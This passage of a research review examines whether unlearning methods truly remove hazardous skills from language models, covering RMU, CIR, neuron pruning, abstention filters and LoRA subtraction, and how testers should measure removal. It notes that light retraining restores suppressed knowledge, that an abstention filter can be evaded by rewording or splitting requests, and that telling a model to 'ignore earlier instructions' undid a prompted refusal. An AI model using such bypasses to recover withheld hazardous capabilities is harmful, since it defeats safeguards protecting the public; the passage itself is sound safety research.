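| Original | 60% | 65% | 98% |
| Treated, facts lost | 30% | 62% | 97% |
| Treated, skill lost | 30% | 34% | 96% |
| Treated, processing disturbed | 30% | 31% | 35% |

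A model can lose facts and skill together, and its results would then match the third row. Asking it directly for each fact on the sheet would show whether it had lost the facts too. Real results will often fall between the rows, such as a drop of 17 points with the facts supplied, and a developer would have to report them as a partial loss of both facts and skill.

Testers need to run all the conditions on every model, including the original. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct answer to a question with a supporting passage may come from the passage or from what the model already knew. If testers looked only at the treated model's 62%, they couldn't tell whether the fact sheet had helped or the unlearning had failed.

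Writing the fact sheet is the hardest part. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract, but they had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who could see it, so this was a test of reading, like Peng and colleagues' test. To test skill, the sheet has to leave some of the work to the model. For the blank gel, it could give the contents of the control reaction and the melting temperatures of the primers. It shouldn't include the rule that a working control suggests a problem with the sample or the primers, because working that out is part of the diagnosis.

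Testers could check the fact sheet by giving it to a careful reader with no laboratory experience. If the reader solves most of the problems, the problems don't require much skill. Testers could also try the test on a model that knows few facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would rely on supplied evidence instead of memory. One with about a billion parameters answered 3.7% of a set of factual questions from memory, compared with 34.5% for its ordinary counterpart. If the test works, the fact sheet should greatly improve such a model's results on problems within its abilities.

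The number of problems also affects how precisely testers can measure a loss of skill. With 400 problems, the three-point drop in the example has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way if testers treat the two scores as independent, so it is consistent with no loss of skill or a modest one. Comparing the models problem by problem would usually narrow the margin.

### Unseen tasks and harmless neighbours

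A model may have learned to fail only on the kind of material used in the unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models made many errors on the questions used to unlearn a claim, but far fewer on differently worded questions about it. The models also seemed to forget more on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones.

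RMU did better on one check of this kind. Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions from WMDP because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that RMU affects hazardous knowledge beyond what the public questions cover. However, the withheld questions were produced by the same process and in the same format, so they don't test RMU's effect on a new kind of task.

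To test whether a skill has been removed, testers should hold back whole techniques and types of failure from the unlearning, because a person who can diagnose failures can do so even with a technique they have only just learned. Rewording questions or holding back individual ones isn't enough. For example, if a developer uses failed PCRs to train the skill away, the test should include failed cell cultures. If the model fails only on the PCRs, it has lost something much narrower than the ability to troubleshoot.

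Testers also have to check that the model keeps related harmless abilities. An average over many subjects can hide large losses in a few. RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score by only one point, but the model's scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply, even though those sections cover introductory material that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues suspected that their retain set was partly responsible. It consisted of general Wikipedia text, which provided little information about where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins.

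They also tried RMU on three harmless subjects, with a related subject that the model was supposed to keep:

| Subject to forget | Score | Related subject to keep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |

The method removed economics with little damage to the neighbouring subject. When the target was law, the neighbouring subject lost 34 points and law itself lost only 29, so the method was not selective there. A developer trying to remove a skill should report the same comparison for the closest legitimate tasks, such as fixing a failed yeast culture or a hospital diagnostic test. Those tasks should also mention some of the forbidden terms, because the "SARS-CoV-2" experiment revealed damage that did not show up on ordinary MMLU questions.

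### How much retraining restores the skill

A model could pass all these checks and still have the skill in a form that a little training would bring back. One way to search for it is to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal numbers. Li and colleagues found that probes did only slightly better than chance on RMU-treated models, and took this as a sign that RMU hadn't merely hidden the knowledge. But when they retrained an RMU-treated model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered, so a failed probe is weak evidence of removal.

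A small amount of retraining can restore performance that unlearning seemed to remove. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which an RMU-treated model scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions. After retraining on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, almost as high as the original model's 64.4%. Five examples of harmless text can't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so it must still have had most of them after RMU.

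The same thing happens with written answers. In examples from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a treated model produced nothing informative, but after light retraining it answered about as well as the original model. Such results help explain the conclusions of *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026). It concludes that benchmarks such as WMDP can detect suppression but can't certify removal, and that none of the methods reviewed produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set.

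A recovered score isn't always proof of hidden knowledge, though. Feng and colleagues took a model released before the fictional authors in a standard unlearning test were invented. After they trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, it did much better on questions about the others, whom it had never encountered. It had presumably learned patterns in how the questions were written. Retraining can therefore teach a model to pass the test, and a tester could mistake this for recovered knowledge.

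The remedy is the comparison with a model that never had the skill, which testers can express as a ratio:

retraining ratio = examples needed to restore the skill / examples needed to teach it from scratch

where both models have to reach the same score on new tasks. If the treated model needs 200 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000 (again invented numbers), the ratio is 0.02 and the method has only suppressed the skill. A ratio near 1 would be good evidence of removal. Feng and colleagues also found that recovery tends to take fewer examples when the retraining material has the same format as the unlearning material, so testers should try several formats and report the lowest ratio.

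O'Brien and colleagues have built the comparison model for facts by filtering most of the relevant text out of the training data. They paid $476,000 for the computing to pre-train their models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest models would cost far more. For a skill, it isn't clear which text to leave out. An earlier snapshot of the same model, saved before the skill appeared, would be a cheaper substitute. But the snapshot would also be worse at almost everything else, so it would learn the skill more slowly, and the treated model would look less thoroughly unlearned by comparison than it was.

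The difficulty of retraining also depends on who has to supply the examples. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run a hundred steps of retraining can probably run several thousand, and that getting good data on a hazardous subject is more likely to be the obstacle. That obstacle may be much smaller for a skill. Worked examples of failed experiments with harmless bacteria are easy to find, and if they restore troubleshooting in general, an attacker may not need any hazardous data. Testers should therefore retrain the treated model on harmless examples first, then check whether the dangerous skill has come back along with the harmless one.

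## Whether facts and skills are stored separately in a model

If harmless examples can bring back a dangerous skill, one likely reason is that the model uses the same weights for the harmless tasks and the dangerous skill. To remove a skill by changing weights, a developer needs to find weights that the skill depends on but little else does, and it isn't obvious that such weights exist.

Facts and skills could be stored in roughly three ways. They may use separate weights, so that a developer could delete either without damaging the other. They may share some weights, so that deleting one does some damage to the other. Or they may use the same mechanism, in which case a skill such as troubleshooting would just be the recall of many stored cases, and removing enough facts would remove the skill too. Even if facts and skills are fully separate, removing a dangerous skill might also remove a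 harmless one, because the model might use the same weights to diagnose dangerous and harmless experiments.

### What models learn facts and procedures from

The direct way to find out what a training document contributed to a model is to leave it out, train the model again and compare. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. These calculate how putting slightly more emphasis on one document in training would have changed the model's weights, and how that change would have affected the probability of a particular answer:

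influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the model's error on document x, f measures how probable the answer is, and ∇ is the rate of change as the weights change. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the finished model. A high score means the document made the answer more likely.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. It ranked five million training documents by their influence on 80 answers from each model. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain. The rest needed simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

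For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Ruis and colleagues did find answers to individual steps in the data for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked lower.

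The documents that did rank highly for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. A formula or code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such documents in common. Neither did most of the control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so similar wording probably isn't the main explanation.

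These results are evidence against identical mechanisms for facts and reasoning, if that means the model reasons by looking up stored answers. They don't show that facts and procedures end up in different weights, since two kinds of document could change the same weights. Ruis and colleagues also counted only the feed-forward weights in each layer, which process each word separately, and left out the attention weights, which carry information between words and may do some of the reasoning. They searched only a sample of the training data, so the most important documents for reasoning could be rare ones outside it, though they give good reasons to doubt this.

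To keep a model from learning to calculate slopes, a developer would have to remove mathematics lessons, programs that happen to use the formula, and a lot of forum discussion. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common among the documents that most influenced reasoning as in the training data overall. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that data filtering works best on knowledge.

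Influence scores can't show how filtering the training data would affect a model. Removing one example may make no difference while thousands of similar examples remain, whereas a filter removes them all together. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also tested the scores themselves in *Under the Influence*, by training small models with and without the text that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. This is a reason for some caution about Ruis and colleagues' rankings, although Ruis and colleagues also read many of the top documents and found the procedures there.

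Retraining experiments give more direct evidence about filtering, but their results conflict. In an experiment described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text, and the model still learned the construction from related ones. In an experiment by Oba and colleagues, models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Both experiments concern grammar, and it is hard to say which result applies better to laboratory skill.

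A model may learn some of what it needs for reasoning from data that isn't about any subject. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics after first training on abstract data generated by simple rules. An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that different kinds of abstract data improved different abilities. A filter that removes text about dangerous subjects would not remove any of this data.

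### Sorting weights by how widely the model uses them

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined model weights directly. A direction in the weights has high curvature if a small change along it quickly increases the model's errors, and is flat if the errors barely change.

When a model has memorised a passage word for word, its error on that passage rises steeply if the relevant weights change. Each memorised passage depends on a different direction in the space of weights, and a change that ruins one passage makes no difference to the rest. The error averaged over a large amount of text is therefore almost flat along these directions, but it remains curved along directions that many texts rely on. This allowed Merullo and colleagues to use average curvature to separate widely used parts of the model from narrowly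 used ones.

They ran about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. For each table of weights W in the feed-forward parts, they recorded the numbers going in and the error signals coming back. From these they found the main directions of the inputs, v<sub>j</sub>, and of the error signals, u<sub>i</sub>, and rewrote the table as a sum of components:

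W = Σ C<sub>ij</sub> u<sub>i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>ᵀ

The estimated curvature of each component is λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>, where λ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub> measure how strong the two directions are in the data. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this only in layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32 layers. The deletion itself needed no forget set, though they used known memorised passages to choose the layers.

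Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. Other abilities changed by very different amounts:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| Trivia with a source page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
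| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The shares are calculated from the published scores. Arithmetic was damaged more than trivia recall, even though it is a skill, since it applies to numbers the model has never seen together. Without the two rows on mathematics, the results would look like a fairly clean split, with recall damaged and reasoning intact.

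In one word problem, the edited model still followed the right procedure but got the final sum wrong. The task was to find the total number of sheep in three cities, where the first has 20, the second has four times as many as the first, and the third has twice as many as the second. The model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote down 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised weights that few other tasks use. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

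The edit also affected facts unevenly. Accuracy on the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as who runs a company, fell by 78%. The edit seems to have separated widely used weights, which support well-known facts and logic, from narrowly used ones, which support obscure facts and arithmetic. This fits overlapping storage of facts and skills better than separate storage.

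Arithmetic looked like general procedure in Ruis and colleagues' study and like memorisation in this one, but the two studies measured different things. A model could learn arithmetic from a wide range of documents and still carry it out with a small set of specialised weights. Ruis and colleagues also scored the whole written solution, including the steps that the edited model still got right.

This edit does nearly the opposite of what a developer would need to remove troubleshooting. It weakened recall, left most logical reasoning in place, and had little effect when the model could read the relevant page. Deleting the widely used components instead would presumably ruin the model for every task. The damage to arithmetic is more hopeful because it suggests that a skill can depend on a narrow component that a developer could delete. The ability to write a working software attack might also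 depend on such a component, but nobody has shown that it does.

The evidence that facts and skills are stored separately would be stronger if another edit damaged logic but spared recall. Without one, the results could mean only that recall is more fragile than the kinds of logic tested. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim that the removal is permanent, and they expect that memorised text could return after further training.

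### Unlearning that avoids shared representations

The overlap between a target and the rest of what a model has learned may also explain why unlearned facts so often come back. Sondej and Yang (2025) estimate in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that training a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" also weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The training can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact, but also by disrupting the meaning of "capital" or the prediction that an answer follows "is". Most of the change affects these general representations (patterns in the model's internal numbers). When an attacker later retrains the model on other facts, these representations recover, and so does the unlearned fact.

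CIR tries to prevent this by removing the general part of each change before applying it. An ordinary update to the weights multiplies the numbers entering a part of the network, a, by the error signals coming back. CIR first finds the patterns that recur most in those numbers across the unlearning texts. These are the average and 24 principal components, the directions in which the numbers vary most. It then subtracts them:

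a<sub>pure</sub> = a′ − Σ (a′ · PC<sub>i</sub>) PC<sub>i</sub>

where a′ is a after removing the part that lies along the average, and PC<sub>i</sub> are the principal components. CIR does the same to the error signals with 36 components. What remains should be specific to the fact.

Sondej and Yang tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. They report that CIR lowered accuracy on the biology questions more than 30 times as much as the best rival method did, and disturbed the model's general performance 30 times less. The first ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points. The rival's lasting effect was therefore about three points at most, and even a moderate improvement on that would be a large multiple.

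They also found that unlearning survived retraining if it raised the model's error on harmless text by less than 0.1%, but that retraining could usually undo any further unlearning. This suggests that at least some facts have representations separate enough from general ones for a developer to target.

The evidence from CIR is much less encouraging for skills. The WMDP questions came from a subset from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates and questions that tested skill. CIR also treats whatever is common across texts as irrelevant. Sondej and Yang accept that this assumption suits facts but not tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may depend on very common representations. Troubleshooting probably has the same problem. Comparing a result with a control and ruling out causes would recur in nearly every example in the forget set, so CIR would subtract those patterns and mostly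 target the names of particular organisms and reagents.

### Neurons and layers linked to skills

Other researchers start from a task and look for the parts of the model associated with it. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) identified neurons, the individual processing units, whose activity predicted the right answer to a language task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Similar tasks had similar skill neurons, and disturbing the neurons for one task hurt performance on tasks of the same type more than on others. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) found that 256 neurons or fewer were enough for the best accuracy on most tasks, while factual tasks needed more. By this measure, some skills are more compact than factual knowledge, which would make them easier to target for removal.

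However, a neuron's activity can predict an answer without helping to produce it. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) objects that this activity depends on the input and on many weights elsewhere. It looks instead for the weights behind a skill by grafting, which means copying a small set of weights from a model trained on a task into the original model and testing whether the ability transfers. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) used a related method to restore multilingual reasoning that a model had lost in later training, changing only a small fraction of the weights. The signals for different abilities stayed distinct, although the weights the method picks may depend on the example questions used to find them.

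Such transfers are the best evidence that skills are stored separately, but transferring a skill is easier than deleting one. A small set of weights may be enough to switch on a skill the rest of the model nearly has. Deleting those weights might disable the skill only until the model is trained a little more. Sondej and Yang cite work by Lo and colleagues in which a model that had lost some neurons quickly relearned by using others with similar meanings.

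Neurons can also serve more than one purpose. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a study in which adjusting about 5% of a model's neurons restored 90% of its safe behaviour. Many of those neurons also contributed to the model's helpfulness, but with different patterns of activity. If dangerous and harmless troubleshooting share neurons, deleting them would damage both skills, so a developer would have to change how the model uses those neurons instead. Some experiments have tried to delete whole skills by pruning or adjusting neurons.

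Knowledge and reasoning may be partly separated by layer. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared models' quick answers with their step-by-step answers and concluded that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. This assumes that quick answers rely only on recall, which may not be true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks and studied the internal activity of a few with 7 or 8 billion weights. Activity differed systematically between tasks that relied on knowledge and those that relied on reasoning. But Wang and colleagues describe a continuum, since most tasks need both, and they don't claim that any layer causes either ability. Merullo and colleagues' edit also counts somewhat against a simple division by layer, because changing three fairly late layers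 damaged the recall of facts.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in the numbers a model computes while processing text can separate reasoning questions from factual ones. That doesn't mean that different weights answer them, since a model could distinguish the two kinds of question and still use the same weights for both.

Recall and reasoning affect each other even if a model stores facts and skills separately. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models that reasoned before answering could produce facts they almost never produced otherwise, partly because recalling related facts led them to the right one. *MemoReason* (2026) gave models the same reasoning problems with real and invented content, and found that stored knowledge affected the reasoning in more complicated ways than by supplying a remembered answer. Damage to one ability could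 therefore lower scores on tests of the other, and a tester might wrongly conclude that both were gone.

### How far this applies to dangerous skills

These results fit best with the view that facts and skills overlap in how they are stored. If they used identical mechanisms, it would be hard to explain how an edit could damage recall and leave logic almost untouched. But arithmetic suffered along with obscure facts, so complete separation is also unlikely. The amount of overlap matters more to a developer than whether any exists, and it probably differs from skill to skill.

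None of these studies tested a hazardous skill, or even the troubleshooting of a harmless experiment. CIR came closest, but it tested only facts. The other studies mostly tested simple skills, such as doing sums, true-or-false logic and judging the tone of a text. Troubleshooting combines several abilities, which a model may store in different ways. If Merullo and colleagues' results carry over to troubleshooting, knowledge of an unusual cause of failure would be stored like other obscure facts, while the reasoning that rules out the alternatives would rely on widely used components. A developer might then be able to remove knowledge of the unusual causes but not the reasoning.

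Researchers have most closely examined the internals of models with between 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and the leading models of 2026 may be organised differently. Ruis and colleagues found a stronger contrast between facts and reasoning in the larger of their two models, which is slight evidence that the two become easier to tell apart as models grow. They did not study post-training. If a model learns to exploit software by practising at that stage, the skill could end up in a compact set of weights that a developer can find, or in many small changes to weights that the model also uses for ordinary programming.

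## Experiments that removed coding, arithmetic and other whole competencies

Several teams have tried to remove a whole skill from a language model. They mostly chose coding or school mathematics, which are harmless to study and easy to score. In some experiments, the model's score on the target skill fell to zero or nearly zero. But few teams tried to restore the skill by retraining, so it is often unclear whether they removed it or only suppressed it.

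### Deleting neurons and weights

An early attempt came from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They ran two kinds of text through a model, program code from the website GitHub and general text with most of the code filtered out, and recorded how active each neuron was. They then gave each neuron a score:

score = average activity on code / (average activity on other text + ε)

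where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a high score is active on code and mostly quiet otherwise. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the rest and repeated this up to 50 times. They recalculated because other parts of a model sometimes take over the work of deleted ones.

The experiments measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, lowering accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on other text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on other text fell by 20%. The damage was selective but grew gradually, and the model never lost all its coding ability while keeping everything else intact. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code in general.

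Next-token accuracy is a poor measure of programming ability. Much of a program, such as its closing brackets, is easy to predict, so a model can score fairly well without being able to write anything useful. But one wrong token can stop a program from running, so a 35% loss of accuracy may be enough to ruin most of what the model writes. In that case, the method would be more effective than it appears from accuracy alone.

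Pochinkov and Schoots also found that the results differed between models. In OPT-1.3B, deleting feed-forward neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 points between the performance drops on code and on other text, compared with 28.4 points for neurons in the attention layers. In Pythia-1.4B, both figures were about 46 points. OPT's developers had used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and Pythia's had not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, though the two models differ in other ways too. If so, developers could train a model in a way that makes its skills easier to remove later.

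The researchers did not establish whether the models had lost knowledge of how programming works or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of code. Asking the models to describe an algorithm in plain English would have helped distinguish the two. The researchers expected deletion to be more permanent than other ways of controlling a model, but did not test this by retraining because of the cost.

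Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, deleted individual weights instead of whole neurons, and tested whether the models could still write working programs. For each weight θ they calculated

importance = Σ<sub>d</sub> |θ × Σ<sub>x in d</sub> ∂L(x)/∂θ|

where L(x) is the model's error on text x and d is a group of texts, such as those in one programming language. This estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They took the weights that ranked in the top 0.5% for code, left out any that also ranked in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia articles, and set the rest to zero. As a control, they deleted the same number of other weights of similar size from the same parts of the model.

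The table gives the results for three models. HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems, graded by running the answers. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and HellaSwag tests common sense with multiple-choice questions.

| Model and test | Before | Code weights deleted | Control weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 62.8% | 0.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.5% | 18.0% | 74.5% |
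| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 78.6% | 68.4% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 38.4% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 54.0% | 32.0% | 39.0% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 82.4% | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | 48.8% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | 69.2% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

In the control, deleting a similar set of weights did little harm to coding, so the collapse must come from which weights Kum and colleagues chose. But Llama-3.1-8B also lost more than three-quarters of its mathematics score, and Kum and colleagues call the weights "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, nearly doubled from 8.29 to 15.25. The smaller Llama model's mathematics score fell much less, so the overlap between the two skills seems to vary between models.

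Kum and colleagues used code in ten programming languages to find the weights to delete. Python was not among them, but the models still lost their ability in Python, so the deletion must have damaged something that programming languages share. This only partly answers the question that Pochinkov and Schoots left open, because programming languages share a format as well as principles.

Kum and colleagues also compressed or retrained the models in seven ways, then deleted the weights they had identified before making these changes. Coding still fell to zero or close to it in almost every case. This would help a developer who releases several versions of a model and wants to search for the weights only once. It doesn't show that the removal would survive an attacker who retrains the model after the deletion, because Kum and colleagues made their changes before it.

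Broader skills seem harder to remove cleanly. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes small edits to the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, each targeting one of 24 abilities. The edit against translation lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 57.5% without raising perplexity, whereas the edit against language understanding lowered it only from 100% to 96.7%. The edit against language generation lowered accuracy from 100% to 77.8% but raised perplexity from 11 to 51, which suggests that it damaged the model in general, as would be expected since everything a language model does involves generating language.

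### Recognising a request and refusing it

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, developed two methods that change what happens while the model runs, without deleting anything. They tested both on Python coding and school mathematics, with models from Gemma-2B to Llama-3-70B. They measured coding with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and MBPP+, which has about 35 times as many tests for checking the answers.

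The method they call Neuron Adjust starts from the observation that many neurons are active in both coding and mathematics but at different levels. Li, Sun and Weng recorded the average and the spread of each neuron's input on the skill to forget (μ<sub>f</sub> and σ<sub>f</sub>) and on the skill to retain (μ<sub>r</sub> and σ<sub>r</sub>). When the model later produces a value v that looks more typical of the forgotten skill, the method usually replaces it with

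v′ = μ<sub>r</sub> − σ<sub>r</sub>(v − μ<sub>f</sub>)/σ<sub>f</sub>

Suppose a neuron's input averages 4 for coding and 1 for mathematics, with a spread of 1 for both. An input of 5 is one above average for coding, so the method changes it to 0, which is one below average for mathematics. The experiments applied this change to the 0.5% to 3% of neurons whose averages differed most. Stronger adjustment removed more of the target skill but also slightly reduced the other skill.

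The researchers also tried the method on seven human languages. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one of the languages they wanted to keep. They suggest that the model uses some of the same neuron values for several languages.

Their other method, Key Space Detection, uses the activities of all the neurons in a layer, which form a list of numbers as the model processes a request. Li, Sun and Weng recorded these lists for the forget set and defined a box around them by allowing each number to vary by a set amount around its average. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, they could make the box large enough to contain nearly all the mathematics problems without including any of the coding problems. When a new request falls inside the box, the software stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

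Key Space Detection, applied to both arithmetic and coding in Llama-3-70B, cut the model's score from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K, from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP and from 51.1% to 0.5% on MBPP+. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only fell from 64.9% to 64.8%. For most of the skills tested, the method reduced the score on the target skill by over 80% and scores on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. Each reported result is the best of three runs, which makes the method look somewhat more effective than it is.

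Detecting a request and abstaining doesn't remove the skill, because the model's weights are unchanged. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the check, and the model could still solve the problem. Restoring the skill takes no retraining examples, so the retraining ratio is zero. Neuron Adjust interferes with the model's calculations rather than blocking its answer, but it also leaves the weights unchanged, and an attacker could switch it off just as easily.

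A user may be able to get around the check. A request counts as inside the box only if every number in the list is within its range, so one unusual value among thousands lets the request through. Li, Sun and Weng drew the boxes from the training problems of the same benchmarks they used for testing, and the two sets have a similar style. MBPP+ has stricter tests for the programs, but it doesn't test whether a request worded very differently still falls inside the box. A mathematics problem hidden in a long story, or split over several messages, might fall outside it.

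Abstention can still be useful when a company runs the model on its own computers, because users can't remove the check. It then does the same job as the classifiers some developers already use to block dangerous requests, so testers should judge it as a filter. The methods, including Key Space Detection, are also quick to set up, taking less than 15 minutes for Llama-3-8B on a single graphics processor.

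A developer can also train refusal into the weights. *DUET* (2026) describes a model that refused questions about Harry Potter because of an instruction at the start of its prompt. The instruction lowered its score from 40 to 4.5, but telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the refusing one without the instruction. With no instruction to ignore, this model resisted the same trick better, but the answers may still be in its weights, as with any trained refusal.

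### Subtracting what coding practice adds

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) reduced Llama-3-8B's coding score to zero by changing its weights. They first had the model write its own forget set, because they reasoned that a model's own programs reflect what it has learned better than programs written by people. They gave it the MBPP problems and searched for instructions that made its answers both correct and varied. This produced 1,009 programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original training set.

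They then trained a LoRA module on these programs. LoRA is a common way to train a model cheaply by learning a small set of changes to its weights. Adding the module would make the model write more programs like those in the forget set, so subtracting it should do the opposite. To repair the damage to mathematics, they trained another module on GSM8K and added it, and then trained and subtracted a second coding module:

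final weights = original weights − 4F<sub>0</sub> + R<sub>1</sub> − 0.4F<sub>1</sub>

where F<sub>0</sub> and F<sub>1</sub> are the coding modules and R<sub>1</sub> is the mathematics module. They chose the multipliers by testing the model after each step.

| Step | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 55.3% | 74.4% |
| Subtract the first coding module | 5.3% | 4.5% | 59.6% |
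| Add the mathematics module | 10.6% | 8.5% | 68.2% |
| Subtract the second coding module | 0.3% | 0.0% | 65.1% |

In Xie and colleagues' main comparison, the original model scored slightly higher on coding, with 56.6% on MBPP+. Adding the mathematics module also brought back some coding, which suggests that the two skills overlap. The final model lost about nine points in mathematics, or an eighth of its original score. When they tried RMU on the same model, it kept all its mathematics but still scored 15.9% on MBPP+. The loss in mathematics may therefore come from removing the last of the coding skill, although the two methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

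The mathematics score probably makes the method look more selective than it was. Xie and colleagues trained the mathematics module on GSM8K's training problems and then tested the model on GSM8K. In a repeat with Mistral-7B, the coding score again fell to zero, but the mathematics score rose from 37.6% to 44.1%. The model must have learned some mathematics during the procedure, which could hide damage to what it knew before. A different mathematics test, or a general test such as MMLU, would have been a fairer check on the coding experiment.

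A coding score of zero could also come from broken output. MBPP+ counts a program as correct only if it runs and passes all the tests. A model that can no longer program scores zero, but so does one that leaves out the indentation Python needs, gives the function the wrong name, or answers in prose. The GSM8K score shows that the model could still write sensible solutions to mathematics problems, so its output wasn't broken in general, but it may have been broken whenever a prompt looked like a programming problem.

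Xie and colleagues report pass rates for their coding experiment, which don't show whether a failed program was nonsense or sensible but incorrect. Nonsense is a realistic possibility, because Li, Sun and Weng saw it when they tried selective pruning as a comparison. Pruning worked fairly well for removing mathematics and keeping coding, but when they used it to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons.

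Testers could ask a model that scores zero on coding to copy a finished program, as in the condition where the text supplies the answer. If it can't, the zero is little evidence about its programming skill. Testers could also ask it what a short program prints, which of two programs contains a mistake, or how to sort a list, explained only in words. A model that does well on these has kept much of the skill but lost the ability to write it as code.

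Xie and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would restore coding either. Given their method, an obvious attack would be to train a new module on ordinary programs, which are easy to find, and add it to the model.

### Training a fresh model on the outputs

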